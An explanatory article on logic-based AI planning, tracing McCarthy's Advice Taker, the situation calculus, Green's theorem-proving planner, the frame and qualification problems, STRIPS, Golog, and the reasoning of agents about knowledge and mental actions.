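# Agents that plan by logical inference, and the problem of mental actions

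## Programs that decide what to do by inference

Logical artificial intelligence is an approach in which a program stores its knowledge and goals as sentences in a formal language and chooses its actions by drawing conclusions from those sentences. Such a program is called a logical agent. The American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the approach in November 1958 at a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes in Teddington, England. Planning, the search for actions that will reach a goal, became its largest field of work.

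Most of that work concerns actions on the outside world, such as moving a box or opening a door. But an agent that reasons also draws inferences, takes up subgoals and looks around. Researchers have tried several times to formalize these steps in the same way as movements, and the difficulty of doing so goes back to the earliest papers.

In logic, a sentence is an expression that is true or false once its symbols have meanings. For example, `at(car, home)` is a sentence if `at` stands for a relation between things and places. A rule of inference lets one derive a new sentence from certain existing ones. The best known rule, modus ponens, gives *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A proof guarantees that its last sentence is true only if the premises are true.

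### The Advice Taker

The written version of the talk is McCarthy (1960), *Programs with Common Sense*. McCarthy called his program the Advice Taker because he hoped that one could improve its behaviour by giving it new facts instead of rewriting it, as he explained in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963). Programmers instruct a machine mainly by a sequence of orders, whereas people instruct each other mainly by describing the circumstances and adding a few orders about what they want. McCarthy thought descriptions had large advantages because they have logical consequences, their order matters less, and the person giving them needs to know less about the recipient's state.

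The core of the design is an "immediate deduction routine", which takes a list of premises and writes down everything that follows from them in one step. Some of the conclusions are ordinary statements. Others have the form `do(...)` and are orders, which the program carries out before running the routine again. McCarthy expected the intelligence to lie in the procedures that choose the premises, not in the routine itself. The program has to choose because running the routine on everything it knows would take too long.

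His worked example is a man who sits at his desk at home and has to get to the airport. The car is at home as well, so the answer is to walk to the car and drive. The program starts from five facts about places: `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)` and `at(airport, county)`. It has a rule that `at` is transitive (if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county), and two further facts, `walkable(home)` and `drivable(county)`. The remaining premises are these, where a comma means "and":

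| Premise | In words |
|---|---|
| `walkable(x), at(p,x), at(q,x), at(I,p) → can(go(p,q,walking))` | If p and q lie in a walkable place and I am at p, I can walk from p to q |
| `drivable(x), at(p,x), at(q,x), at(car,p), at(I,car) → can(go(p,q,driving))` | If p and q lie in a drivable place, the car is at p and I am at the car, I can drive from p to q |
| `did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y)` | Once I have gone from x to y, I am at y |
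| `want(at(I,airport))` | The goal |
| `(x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x,y,z)` | If x makes action y possible, and doing y brings about z, then from x one can ultimately achieve z by y |
| `canachult(x,y,z), canachult(z,u,v) → canachult(x,prog(y,u),v)` | Two such actions chain into a program: first y, then u |
| `x, canachult(x,prog(y,z),w), want(w) → do(y)` | If x holds, and a program starting from x achieves something wanted, do its first action |

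The deduction takes eight steps. The walking rule, applied to the home, yields "if I am at the desk, I can walk to the car". The driving rule, applied to the county, yields "if I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport". The rule about going adds that after the walk I am at the car, and after the drive I am at the airport. The program then pairs each ability with its outcome, which gives two `canachult` sentences, and chains these into one, which states that the sequence "walk, then drive" leads from the desk to the airport. Since the man is at the desk and wants to be at the airport, the last rule produces `do(go(desk,car,walking))`, which ends the deduction and starts the walk.

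The conclusion is only an order to take the first leg, the walk to the car. McCarthy insisted on this when he answered his critics at Teddington, saying he did not mean that anyone could get to the airport by deduction alone. To drive, the program has to reason again from the car. The premises do not quite allow this, because the rule that issues orders covers two-part programs, and McCarthy admitted that he had not yet worked out how to treat a single action as a one-part program. A deeper problem is that the sentence `at(I, desk)` does not specify when it holds, and nothing in the premises removes it after the walk.

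### Bar-Hillel's objection

The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel opened the discussion by saying the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He complained of "highly unclear philosophical, or pseudo-philosophical assumptions" in its first part but, for lack of time, concentrated on the example. He argued that if `at` means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, it is not transitive, or everything would be near everything else. He also objected that a taxi might be cheaper than driving, that the man might cancel his flight, and that the premises left out when he had to be at the airport and how fast the car went. Finally, he asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that matter.

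McCarthy had a fair reply on `at`, which he meant as shorthand for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. The taxi objection is harder for him to answer. Under his last rule, the Advice Taker derives an instruction to take the first step of any program that reaches a wanted result, and the rule provides no way to compare programs. If one added suitable premises about taxis, the Advice Taker would therefore derive a second instruction alongside the first. McCarthy granted that practical problems would need a more complex model. But unlike Bar-Hillel, he held that the conceptual difficulties were already present in the toy example, and that solving them there would make the added complexity easy to handle.

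Oliver Selfridge, another participant, defended McCarthy in a way that McCarthy did not want. He said that the test of a program is whether it works, and that McCarthy was wrong to assume logic because a program should have to come up with it. McCarthy maintained that the logic should be faultless, even though nobody could guarantee the premises.

McCarthy conceded Bar-Hillel's point that the paper rested on what McCarthy called "unstated philosophical assumptions", because anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds some theory of knowledge into it. Eleven years later he and Patrick Hayes stated the assumptions in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), which they described as partly an answer to Bar-Hillel's comment. They presuppose that the physical world exists and already contains some intelligent machines, namely people;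 that the senses supply information about this world which a machine can express internally; and that both common sense and science are roughly right. They also propose that a theory of knowledge is too vague if one could not, even in principle, write a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it. The paper answers the complaint that the assumptions were unstated, but it argues for few of them.

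### The reasoning program and the Missouri program

McCarthy and Hayes restated the Advice Taker as a "reasoning program", or RP. RP may store pictures or maps in whatever form is convenient, but its main data structure is the sentence. Sentences describe its other data structures, its subroutines, its beliefs about how the world behaves, its goals and its opinion of its own progress. RP searches for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem, then executes it.

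They also describe a simpler program than RP, the Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me". An experimenter gives it a proof one step at a time, and it checks each step but does no searching itself. If the proof shows that it should carry out a strategy, it does so.

The Missouri program is meant to separate two parts of artificial intelligence. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts represented, and the heuristic part is to find that solution. In the airport example, whether the premises imply the order to walk is an epistemological question. How the program finds those premises among everything else in its memory, and how it chooses the right eight steps from all the steps it could take, are heuristic questions. The Missouri program needs only the epistemological part, and McCarthy and Hayes confined their paper to that.

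The division also applies to Bar-Hillel's technical complaints. The missing clock and the missing taxi are failures of representation, which a better set of sentences could repair. His question about how to pick out the relevant facts is heuristic, and it has lasted longer. In 1958 McCarthy promised that the Advice Taker's heuristics would themselves be sentences, which the program could reason about and an adviser could improve. In a draft, *Mental situations* (1988), he recalled the promise and wrote that he knew of no progress on it. He later credited Josefina Sierra with some progress in his glossary *A Lot of Concepts* (1999). On the glossary's opening page, *Introduction* (1999), he still counted both the epistemological and the heuristic problems as unsolved. He thought the epistemological problems were more fundamental, because their solution would determine what the heuristic ones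 looked like.

### Situations, actions and strategies

To prove that a strategy will work, an agent needs sentences about what actions do. These sentences need some way to represent time, which the airport premises lacked. McCarthy introduced the main way of doing this in 1963 for the Advice Taker. He and Hayes developed it into what is now called the situation calculus, a way of writing facts about situations and how actions change them. One of their examples is a person with a key standing at a safe.

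A situation, *s*, is the complete state of the universe at an instant. No agent can describe one completely, so it only ever has some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value can differ from one situation to another: whether the safe is open, who has the key, what time it is. One writes the situation in as an extra argument, so that `has(p, k, s)` means that person *p* has key *k* in situation *s*. An action is something *p* can do, such as `opens(sf, k)`, the act of opening safe *sf* with key *k*. The expression `result(p, σ, s)` names the situation that comes about when *p* carries out σ, starting from *s*. The law about safes then reads:

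`at(p,sf,s) ∧ has(p,k,s) ∧ fits(k,sf) → open(sf, result(p, opens(sf,k), s))`

In words: if *p* is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then in the situation that results from opening it with the key, the safe is open. (The symbol ∧ means "and".)

The σ in `result(p, σ, s)` can be more than one action. It can be a strategy, which McCarthy and Hayes write like a computer program, with actions in sequence and with tests and loops. Suppose that the person starts on the other side of the room. The strategy is then to walk to the safe and open it, and the agent has to prove that the safe is open in

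`result(p, opens(sf,k), result(p, walk-to(sf), s))`

To do this, it needs a sentence stating that walking to the safe puts *p* at the safe, and another stating that *p* still has the key after the walk. Having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged is the frame problem, which the next section covers. The two sentences about the man at his desk can now be on the same list without conflict, because he is at the desk in *s* and at the car in the situation that results from walking there.

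### Strategies that are purely intellectual

A mental action is something an agent does that changes its own beliefs, goals or plans, such as drawing an inference or making an observation. Turning a key, by contrast, changes the safe. McCarthy began using the term this way much later, when he set out to apply the situation calculus to an agent's own states of mind. His abstract *Mental Situation Calculus* (1986) lists making an inference as one of the possible mental actions.

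The idea is older than the term. In the airport example, the program finds out that the man is at his desk by observation rather than from memory. McCarthy supplied the rule `want(at(I,x)) → do(observe(where am I))`, from which the program deduces an order to find out where it is. It gains the premise by obeying that order. The program also begins by inspecting its own list of goals. The routine that deduces and obeys is itself one of the orders the program may obey, so a conclusion can start more reasoning as well as a physical action such as walking.

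The program walks because it has inferred what walking will achieve, but it observes because a rule attaches the order to observe directly to the goal, with no premise describing what observing will achieve. McCarthy noticed that many of his higher-level heuristics had this stimulus-response form, and he conjectured that the difference between unconscious and conscious thought in people is the difference between merely obeying rules and reasoning with sentences.

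By 1969 the goal had become more ambitious. McCarthy and Hayes wrote that part or all of one of RP's strategies "may be purely intellectual", meaning that it may consist of a search for a strategy, a proof or some other intellectual object that meets given criteria. Taken literally, this means RP could prove that a certain course of thinking will solve its problem, and then carry it out.

Their formalism has no axiom for what drawing an inference does, although it has one by which looking up a telephone number gives a person the right idea of the number. One of their strategies has a person walk seventeen blocks south, turn right and continue to Chestnut Street. The program for it counts blocks with a variable, which they remark has an internal, one might even say mental, significance. But when they rewrite the program so that one can prove things about it, each outward action changes the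 situation, while counting changes only the computer's memory. Reading the street sign appears only as a test, with a comment that it "requires an action, of observation".

An agent can plan to walk to the safe and turn the key because it has sentences that describe the effects of these actions. Can it also have sentences that describe the effects of inferring and observing, and use them to plan its own inferences and observations in the same way?

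## Inferring a strategy from axioms about actions

When the actions are physical, a program can infer a plan from axioms by itself. *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence* (Lee, Tannock and Williams, 1993) credits Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute with the first program to do this. Green's program, QA3, was a theorem prover, which searched for a proof of a given conjecture from a set of axioms. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Green used it to solve puzzles, write short computer programs and plan for a robot.

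### Reading a plan off a proof

Green stated a goal as a claim that something exists. To find out how a monkey can get some bananas, one asks the prover to show that there is a situation in which the monkey has them:

`∃s has(Monkey, Bananas, s)`

(The symbol ∃ means "there is".) QA3 constructed an example while proving that something exists, which not all existence proofs do. An example of a situation is an expression built up with `result` that lists the actions leading to the situation, so the proof contains a plan.

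Earlier proofs about actions did not produce the plan in this way. In 1963 McCarthy derived `canult(monkey, has(monkey,bananas))` from seven premises. The formula means that the monkey can ultimately get the bananas, but to find out how, one has to retrace the derivation.

In the puzzle, the bananas hang from the ceiling out of the monkey's reach, and a box sits in the corner of the room. McCarthy's short note *The Monkey and the Bananas* (1972) gives axioms for the puzzle in the situation calculus. The axioms below are slightly abbreviated. `U` is the place under the bananas, and `result(a, s)` is short for `result(Monkey, a, s)`.

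| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| `at(Box,U,s) ∧ on(Monkey,Box,s) → has(Monkey,Bananas,result(reach,s))` | If the box is under the bananas and the monkey is on it, reaching gets the bananas |
| `at(Box,x,s) → at(Box,x,result(climb,s)) ∧ on(Monkey,Box,result(climb,s))` | Climbing puts the monkey on the box and leaves the box where it was |
| `in(Box,Room,s) ∧ in(Monkey,Room,s) ∧ in(x,Room) ∧ isplace(x) ∧ portable(Box) → at(Box,x,result(move(x),s))` | If the monkey and a portable box are in the room, the monkey can move the box to any place x in the room |

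The note adds that the monkey and the box start in the room and that the box is portable. It leaves out that `U` is a place and that `U` is in the room, both of which a complete proof also needs.

QA3 worked by contradiction. It assumed that the monkey does not have the bananas in any situation, and tried to derive something impossible. Green's addition was to attach a label, the "answer literal", to this assumption, so that it read "either the monkey does not have the bananas in *s*, or *s* is an answer". Whenever a step of the proof replaced *s* by something more specific, the same replacement took place in the label. For the monkey, the proof runs like this:

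| Step | Still to prove | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal | `has(Monkey,Bananas,s)` | `s` |
| Apply the law of reaching | `at(Box,U,s1)` and `on(Monkey,Box,s1)` | `result(reach,s1)` |
| Apply the law of climbing to both | `at(Box,U,s2)` | `result(reach,result(climb,s2))` |
| Apply the law of moving, with x = U | `in(Box,Room,s3)`, `in(Monkey,Room,s3)`, `in(U,Room)`, `isplace(U)`, `portable(Box)` | `result(reach,result(climb,result(move(U),s3)))` |
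| Use the five facts, with s3 = Start | nothing | `result(reach,result(climb,result(move(U),Start)))` |

The proof works backward from the goal, so it finds the last action first. To execute the plan, the monkey reads the final expression from the inside out, so it moves the box under the bananas, climbs onto it and then reaches.

QA3 solved a slightly more detailed version of the puzzle with a 21-line proof, generating only 28 clauses (sentences in the standard form that the prover uses). Green called his version "an unrealistic axiomatization of this unrealistic problem". The Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, was harder. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 easily solved the puzzle for three discs, generating 98 clauses. But several people had tried their own axioms, and many of these led to no solution. Sets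 of axioms that describe a puzzle equally well can differ greatly in how long the prover has to search.

A successful proof may not yield a usable plan. Green considered a machine that has to get from *a* to *d*. Action *i* takes it from *a* to either *b* or *c*, and the axioms do not determine which. From *b* it can reach *d* by action *j*, and from *c* by action *k*. The prover can show that the machine can reach *d*, but its answer is "*i* then *j*, or *i* then *k*", which leaves open whether to do *j* or *k* after *i*. Green therefore added axioms for a test and for a conditional choice. The answer then becomes a small program: do *i*, then if the machine is at *b* do *j*, otherwise do *k*.

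### Proving that a strategy with loops works

The monkey's plan has a fixed length. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove things about strategies that repeat an action until some condition holds. Their example is John's walk home from the office. In the first loop, he walks south until he has counted 17 blocks. He then turns right, and in the second loop he walks on, checking the street signs, until he reaches Chestnut Street.

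Their method comes from the computer scientist Zohar Manna, who had developed it for ordinary computer programs. It introduces a predicate for each loop. `q1(n, s)` stands for "John has walked *n* blocks south and is now in situation *s*", and `q2(s)` for "John is looking at a street sign in situation *s*". With John's name left out of `result`, the strategy turns into these sentences, in addition to the premise that he starts at his office in `s0`:

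- `q1(0, result(face(South), s0))`
- `q1(n,s) → if n = 17 then q2(result(walk-a-block, result(turn-right, s))) else q1(n+1, result(walk-a-block, s))`
- `q2(s) → if name-on-street-sign(s) ≠ 'Chestnut Street' then q2(result(walk-a-block, s)) else ¬at(John, home(John), s)`

(The symbol ¬ means "not".) The last sentence is deliberately the opposite of what one wants to prove, since it puts John somewhere other than home when he stops. One then tries to show that the sentences contradict the facts about the town, whatever `q1` and `q2` mean. The sentences could all be true together if the walk never ended, because the clause about not being at home would never apply, or if John stopped in the wrong place. A contradiction therefore proves both that the walk ends and that it ends at home.

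The derivation starts with `q1` at 0 and applies the second sentence until *n* is 17. John then turns right and walks a block, and `q2` holds. He walks another block as long as the sign has another name on it. When he reaches Chestnut Street, the last sentence implies that he is not at home, while the facts about the town imply that he is.

McCarthy and Hayes listed what this proof needs: the layout of the streets, the locations of the office and the home, what the sign will read at the right corner, the effects of walking and turning, and an axiom of induction to show that the loop of 17 blocks terminates. It also needs the fact that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks to the right. They remarked that this fact has nothing to do with whether John can walk, and that expressing it might require second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all objects.

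The proof about John only checks a strategy that someone has already written. Checking is enough for the Missouri program, but the reasoning program also has to come up with the loop. Green pointed out that with an axiom of induction, his axioms for the Tower of Hanoi would imply a recursive program that works for any number of discs. He had not run this on QA3.

### The frame problem

The monkey's proof depends on an easily overlooked half of the law of climbing, which is that the box stays where it was. Without it, the proof fails because the axioms don't imply that the box is still under the bananas once the monkey is on top of it. The law of moving doesn't specify what stays the same, and the proof works anyway only because the monkey moves the box first. If the monkey had to do anything else beforehand, someone would have to add to the axioms that it and the box were still in the room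 afterwards.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem with an example in which a person *p* looks up *q*'s number in the telephone book and dials it. Their seven seemingly sufficient premises did not imply that the two would get into conversation, because *q* might have left home or *p* might have lost the telephone during the lookup. McCarthy and Hayes therefore added to the premise about looking up numbers that doing so leaves *q* at home and *p* in possession of the telephone. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc".

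This is the frame problem, and axioms like the two added above are called frame axioms. With *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might need *mn* of them. For 50 actions and 200 fluents, that is 10,000 axioms, nearly all stating that an action leaves something unchanged, such as that climbing a box does not alter the colour of the walls. Lee and colleagues separate two difficulties. Someone has to write all the axioms, and the prover then has to use them to re-establish every fact it needs after every action. Green had noticed the second difficulty in practice, and warned that a prover that must establish many conditions in each situation will take a long time to find a solution.

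In *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1991), the logician Raymond Reiter combined earlier proposals into a solution that needs far fewer axioms. Instead of writing one axiom for each pair of an action and a fluent, one writes a single axiom for each fluent that covers every action at once. Reiter called it a successor state axiom. For the location of the box, it is

`at(Box,x,result(a,s)) ↔ a = move(x) ∨ (at(Box,x,s) ∧ ¬∃y a = move(y))`

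where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". After an action, the box is at *x* if and only if the action moved it to *x*, or it was at *x* already and the action did not move it. Climbing, reaching and every other action that leaves the box alone fall under the last clause, although the axiom does not mention them. One also needs an axiom for each action that states when it is possible, and axioms stating that differently named actions are different. Apart from the latter, the count falls from *mn* to *m* + *n*, or from 10,000 to 250 in the example.

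Successor state axioms also provide a way to answer questions about the future, which is called regression. Suppose the monkey wants to know whether the box will be under the bananas after it has moved the box there and climbed on it:

`at(Box, U, result(climb, result(move(U), Start)))`

One replaces this sentence by the right-hand side of the axiom, with *a* = `climb`. Since climbing is not an act of moving the box, this simplifies to

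`at(Box, U, result(move(U), Start))`

and one applies the axiom again, with *a* = `move(U)`. The right-hand side now contains `move(U) = move(U)`, so the answer is yes. Had the monkey jumped up and down instead of moving the box, the question would have reduced to whether the box was under the bananas at the start, which one can look up. Each replacement removes one action, until only questions about the initial situation remain. Reiter proved that for a large class of sentences this always gives the right answer, in that the original sentence follows from all the axioms exactly when the reduced one follows from the initial facts and the axioms about names.

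The solution assumes that the axiom for each fluent lists everything that can change it. Reiter's subtitle calls it "a simple solution (sometimes)". It becomes less simple when actions have indirect effects. If a cup is on the box, moving the box also moves the cup, and the axiom for the cup's location has to allow for this. The ramification problem is the problem of recording all the consequences of an action, including the indirect ones.

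### The qualification problem

It is just as hard to list everything that an action requires. McCarthy and Hayes saw that their premises about the telephone call were false as stated. Someone may have torn out the page with *q*'s number or inked over the entry. The telephone company may have printed the wrong number, *q* may have got the telephone too recently to be in the book, or *p* may be blind. The telephone system may be out of order, or *q* may suddenly have become incapacitated. Adding a condition can rule out each of these obstacles, but McCarthy and Hayes noted that one can think of as many more obstacles as one likes. McCarthy named this the qualification problem in 1977.

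Unlike the frame problem, the qualification problem can't be solved by spending more time writing axioms. A person with enough time could write 10,000 frame axioms, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a telephone call. Even with a complete list, the agent would have to prove that none of these things had happened before it could prove that it was worth dialling.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed to write instead that if *q* is at home and *p* dials the number, they will *normally* get into conversation. If a conclusion normally holds and is consistent with everything else the agent has written down, the agent may infer that it *probably* holds. The agent can then plan to make the call without first checking the exchange. But if it learns that the telephone system is out of order, the inference fails because the conclusion is no longer consistent with its other sentences.

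This departs from ordinary logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never takes a conclusion away. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when new facts can force the reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. McCarthy and Hayes warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless", and they already saw one obstacle, which is that no general procedure can determine whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others. In practice, an agent would have to use some limited test.

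Three better developed versions appeared in 1980. Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if *x* holds and it is consistent to assume *y*, conclude *z*". Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle added an operator for "is consistent with what is believed". McCarthy's circumscription assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Researchers hoped that all three would also deal with the frame problem, with a general rule that facts normally persist.

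Steve Hanks and McDermott showed in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987) that this hope was premature. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a person. If facts normally persist, the gun should stay loaded during the wait and the shot should kill the person. But the axioms also permit a second story, in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Each story breaks the rule that facts persist once, since the person stops being alive in the first and the gun stops being loaded in the second. The formalisms therefore gave no reason to prefer the first story, which everyone accepts. Vladimir Lifschitz soon found axioms that rule out the second story by requiring that a fact changes only if some action causes it to. A draft by McCarthy, *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces them in an appendix. The repair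 works, but the example showed that simply adding a rule about what is normal does not guarantee sensible answers.

### Giving the theorem prover less to do

Other researchers used logic for part of the problem and ordinary programs for the rest. Green had already begun to do this with the robot at his institute, a cart with a television camera and bumpers but no arm. One of his axioms states that if there is a path from one place to another, the robot can get there by moving along it. He thought it would be very inefficient for the theorem prover to find the path itself, so it called a FORTRAN routine instead.

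Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who worked on the same robot, went much further in *STRIPS: A New Approach to the Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1971). STRIPS stores the current state of the world as a set of sentences that don't mention situations. It represents an action by its preconditions, a list of sentences to delete and a list of sentences to add. To move the box under the bananas, the program checks that the monkey and the box are in the room, deletes `at(Box,Corner)` and adds `at(Box,U)`. All other sentences stay in the set, so STRIPS needs no frame axioms and doesn't have to prove what has stayed the same.

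The theorem prover now only checks whether an action's preconditions, or the goal, hold in a single state. A separate procedure chooses which actions to try by comparing the current state with the goal and looking for an action that would reduce the difference. Fikes and Nilsson took this method from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. In Green's approach, one prover had to both reason about individual states and search through possible sequences of actions, which it could do efficiently only on small problems.

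The delete list is an instruction to the program, so the program cannot draw conclusions from it as it could from an axiom. Lifschitz pointed out in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987) that STRIPS can also go wrong if the stored sentences are too complex. Suppose the set contains "the box is in the corner or the door is open", which is true only because the box is in the corner. When the monkey moves the box, STRIPS deletes `at(Box,Corner)`, but the longer sentence stays in the set, although it is now false. To avoid this, the programmer has to restrict what the program may store or have it delete everything that an action might falsify.

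Golog, a programming language, keeps the axioms about actions and reduces the search by having a person write part of the strategy. Hector Levesque, Reiter and colleagues presented it in *GOLOG: A Logic Programming Language for Dynamic Domains* (1997). A Golog program looks like an ordinary program, with sequences, tests and loops, except that it may leave choices open. For the monkey one could write

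`π x. move(x); climb; reach; has(Monkey,Bananas)?`

where `π x` means "choose some *x*" and the question mark indicates a test that must succeed. The programmer has settled which actions to take and in what order, and the interpreter only has to find out where to put the box.

The interpreter uses the expression `Do(δ, s, s')`, which means that program δ, started in situation *s*, can end in situation *s'*. It tries to prove that `Do(δ, Start, s')` holds for some *s'*, and reads the actions off the expression for *s'*, as Green did. The interpreter has to solve the whole planning problem if the programmer writes only "choose any actions until the monkey has the bananas", but it only has to check that the program can run if the programmer leaves nothing open. Most useful programs leave some choices open and settle the others.

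### Is planning deduction?

McDermott had been one of the logicists, the researchers who followed McCarthy's approach. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he argued that their project rested on the mistaken assumption that one could first write down what people know about the everyday world as axioms and decide later what program would use them. McCarthy and Hayes had made the same separation when they divided artificial intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. McDermott thought this made sense only if the inferences one cares about are deductions, because then the axioms alone determine which conclusions are correct. Otherwise, one cannot say what a set of axioms is good for without describing the program that uses it.

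McDermott held that very few interesting inferences are deductions. When a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, the symptoms do not imply the disease, because something else might have caused them. Logicians had tried to extend logic to cover such cases, but McDermott found the results disappointing, and the example with the gun was part of his evidence. He concluded that researchers would have to write programs and treat representations of knowledge as things those programs manipulate.

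This holds for planning too, even though Green's plans do follow from his axioms. They follow only because the axioms leave out mishaps such as torn pages and broken exchanges. An agent that allows for these can at most conclude that a plan will probably work, and it may also have to decide whether another plan would be better. It does neither by deducing that the goal will come about.

The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed McDermott's paper with replies, including Hayes's *A Critique of Pure Treason*. Ten years earlier, in *In Defence of Logic* (1977), Hayes had argued that logic's main contribution is to give the expressions in a program a definite meaning, so that one can ask whether what the program has stored is true. In his view, using logic this way does not commit a person to any particular method of reasoning. Robert Moore had made a related argument in *The Role of Logic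 in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). An agent often knows that one of two things is true without knowing which, or that somebody has the key without knowing who. Moore argued that any notation that can express such partial knowledge will contain ordinary logic, and that a program needs some ability to deduce in order to use that knowledge.

Another reply is that reasoning that looks non-deductive may be deduction from assumptions. David Poole and colleagues built a system called Theorist on this idea in the 1980s. To diagnose a fault, it looks for hypotheses that, together with the known facts, imply the symptoms. In the telephone example, the agent can likewise assume that the exchange is working and deduce that the call will get through. Lee and colleagues similarly regard all the proposed solutions to the frame, ramification and qualification problems as theories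 about which assumptions to make.

These replies make a persuasive case for logic as a language for stating what an agent knows, and they show that most planning involves some deduction. They are less convincing as an answer to McDermott's point about the axioms. The premises about the telephone do not imply that the exchange is working, so an agent that assumes it is working needs some other way to decide that the assumption is reasonable.

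## Knowing enough to act, and observing in order to know

A plan can be correct and still be useless to an agent that doesn't know enough to carry it out. McCarthy and Hayes noticed this when they replaced the safe that opens with a key by one that opens with a combination. With one name changed, their law for the new safe reads:

`at(p,sf,s) ∧ csafe(sf) → open(sf, result(p, dials(sf,combination(sf)), s))`

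If a person at a combination safe dials its combination, the safe opens. A theorem prover can therefore show that anyone at the safe has a strategy for opening it, which is to dial the combination. This is true, but it does not help someone who does not know the combination.

The law about the key requires that *p* has the key, but McCarthy and Hayes rejected the analogous condition that *p* has the combination. A person who turns the dial correctly will open the safe without having anything, and if the combination is 34125, it is unclear what having 34125 would mean. Someone without the combination lacks knowledge, not an object. A knowledge precondition is a condition on what an agent must know before it can carry out an action or a strategy.

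### Ideas of combinations and telephone numbers

McCarthy and Hayes called a strategy feasible for a person who has the knowledge and abilities to carry it out. They then introduced the expression `idea-of-combination(p,sf,s)`, which stands for whatever number *p* takes to be the combination of the safe in situation *s*. Dialling the combination may not be feasible for *p*, but dialling *p*'s idea of the combination is, because people presumably know their own ideas. One can prove that this opens the safe if one adds the premise

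`idea-of-combination(p,sf,s) = combination(sf)`

which is how McCarthy and Hayes express that *p* knows the combination.

The same device lets a strategy include finding something out. In the telephone example, *p* looks up *q*'s number and then dials *p*'s idea of it. Without the frame conditions, and slightly abbreviated, the premise about the lookup is

`has(p,book,s) ∧ listed(q,book) → idea-of-phone-number(p,q,s') = phone-number(q)`

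where *s'* is the situation that results from the lookup. In that situation, *p*'s idea of the number is the number. When *p* makes the plan, *p* does not yet know which digits to dial, but can already prove that dialling will work when the time comes.

McCarthy and Hayes admitted that they paid "a high price" for this, because they needed a separate function for ideas of each kind of thing a person might have to know, such as combinations or telephone numbers. They would have preferred a single function `idea-of` for any expression. But their language is referentially transparent, meaning that one can always replace an expression with another that stands for the same thing. Suppose *q*'s telephone number is 3217580. Anyone who understands this number has the right idea of 3217580. If we replace "3217580" with "*q*'s number", it follows that anyone who understands the number has the right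 idea of *q*'s number, so everybody would know everybody's telephone number.

Philosophers already had a standard example of this problem, in which King George IV wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of the Waverley novels. Scott was the author, but it does not follow that the king wondered whether Scott was Scott. McCarthy and Hayes expected that a program would eventually need a language that restricts such replacements, because the program has to reason about which of its own strategies are feasible. They counted a strategy as feasible if its text mentions `idea-of-phone-number` and as infeasible if it mentions `phone-number`, although both may stand for the same digits. Their formalism cannot express this judgement about a strategy's text, so a program using it could not reason about which of its strategies are feasible.

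Robert Moore's thesis, published as the report *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980), identifies a further problem. If a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who can work a dial can feasibly dial that sequence, and doing so opens the safe. On McCarthy and Hayes's account, it seems to follow that anyone can open the safe. But a person's ability to open it depends on knowing of some particular number that dialling it will work. Knowing that there is such a number is not enough, since everyone knows that a combination safe has a combination. The equation between the person's idea of the combination and the actual combination doesn't capture this knowledge either, because it also holds for someone who has picked a number at random and happens to be right.

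### A valid proof of a plan that nobody can execute

If the axioms leave out what an agent knows, a theorem prover can also produce plans with tests the agent cannot perform. *How to clear a block* (Manna and Waldinger, 1987) illustrates this with a variant of the monkey puzzle. The monkey knows that one of two boxes, *a* and *b*, contains the bananas and the other a bomb, but it cannot find out which is which.

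One can nevertheless prove that there is a situation in which the monkey has the bananas. The monkey gets them either by going to *a* or by going to *b*. If going to *a* works, the required situation is the one that results from it, and otherwise it is the one that results from going to *b*. The plan that Green's method extracts from this proof amounts to going to *a* if the monkey would have the bananas after going there, and otherwise going to *b*.

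Every step of the proof is valid, but to carry out the test, the monkey would have to inspect a future that comes about only if it goes to box *a*, where the bomb may be. The situation calculus allows such a test because expressions with `result` can name hypothetical situations as well as the present one. Manna and Waldinger therefore developed a variant in which plans are objects separate from situations, and a plan may test only what holds when the agent reaches the test.

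Some tests of the present are impossible too. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, describe an agent that knows there is a treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. They consider three plans:

- If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2.
- Go through the door that leads to the treasure.
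- Go through door 1 or door 2, in such a way that you end up at the treasure.

Each plan provably reaches the treasure, but the agent can't execute any of them because it can't evaluate the test, doesn't know which action the description picks out, or doesn't know which alternative to choose. To reject these plans, a planner needs axioms about what the agent knows.

### Knowledge as what holds in every possible situation

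Moore based his theory on the possible-worlds account of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had developed in 1962. An agent usually has too little information to determine which situation it is in. On this account, it knows exactly what is true in all the situations that are compatible with its information. Let `K(s', s)` mean that in situation *s*, as far as the agent knows, it could be in *s'*. Then

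`Know(P, s)` means `∀s' (K(s',s) → P(s'))`

If the treasure is behind door 1 in some of the situations the agent considers possible and behind door 2 in the rest, the agent knows that the treasure is behind one of the doors, but not which one.

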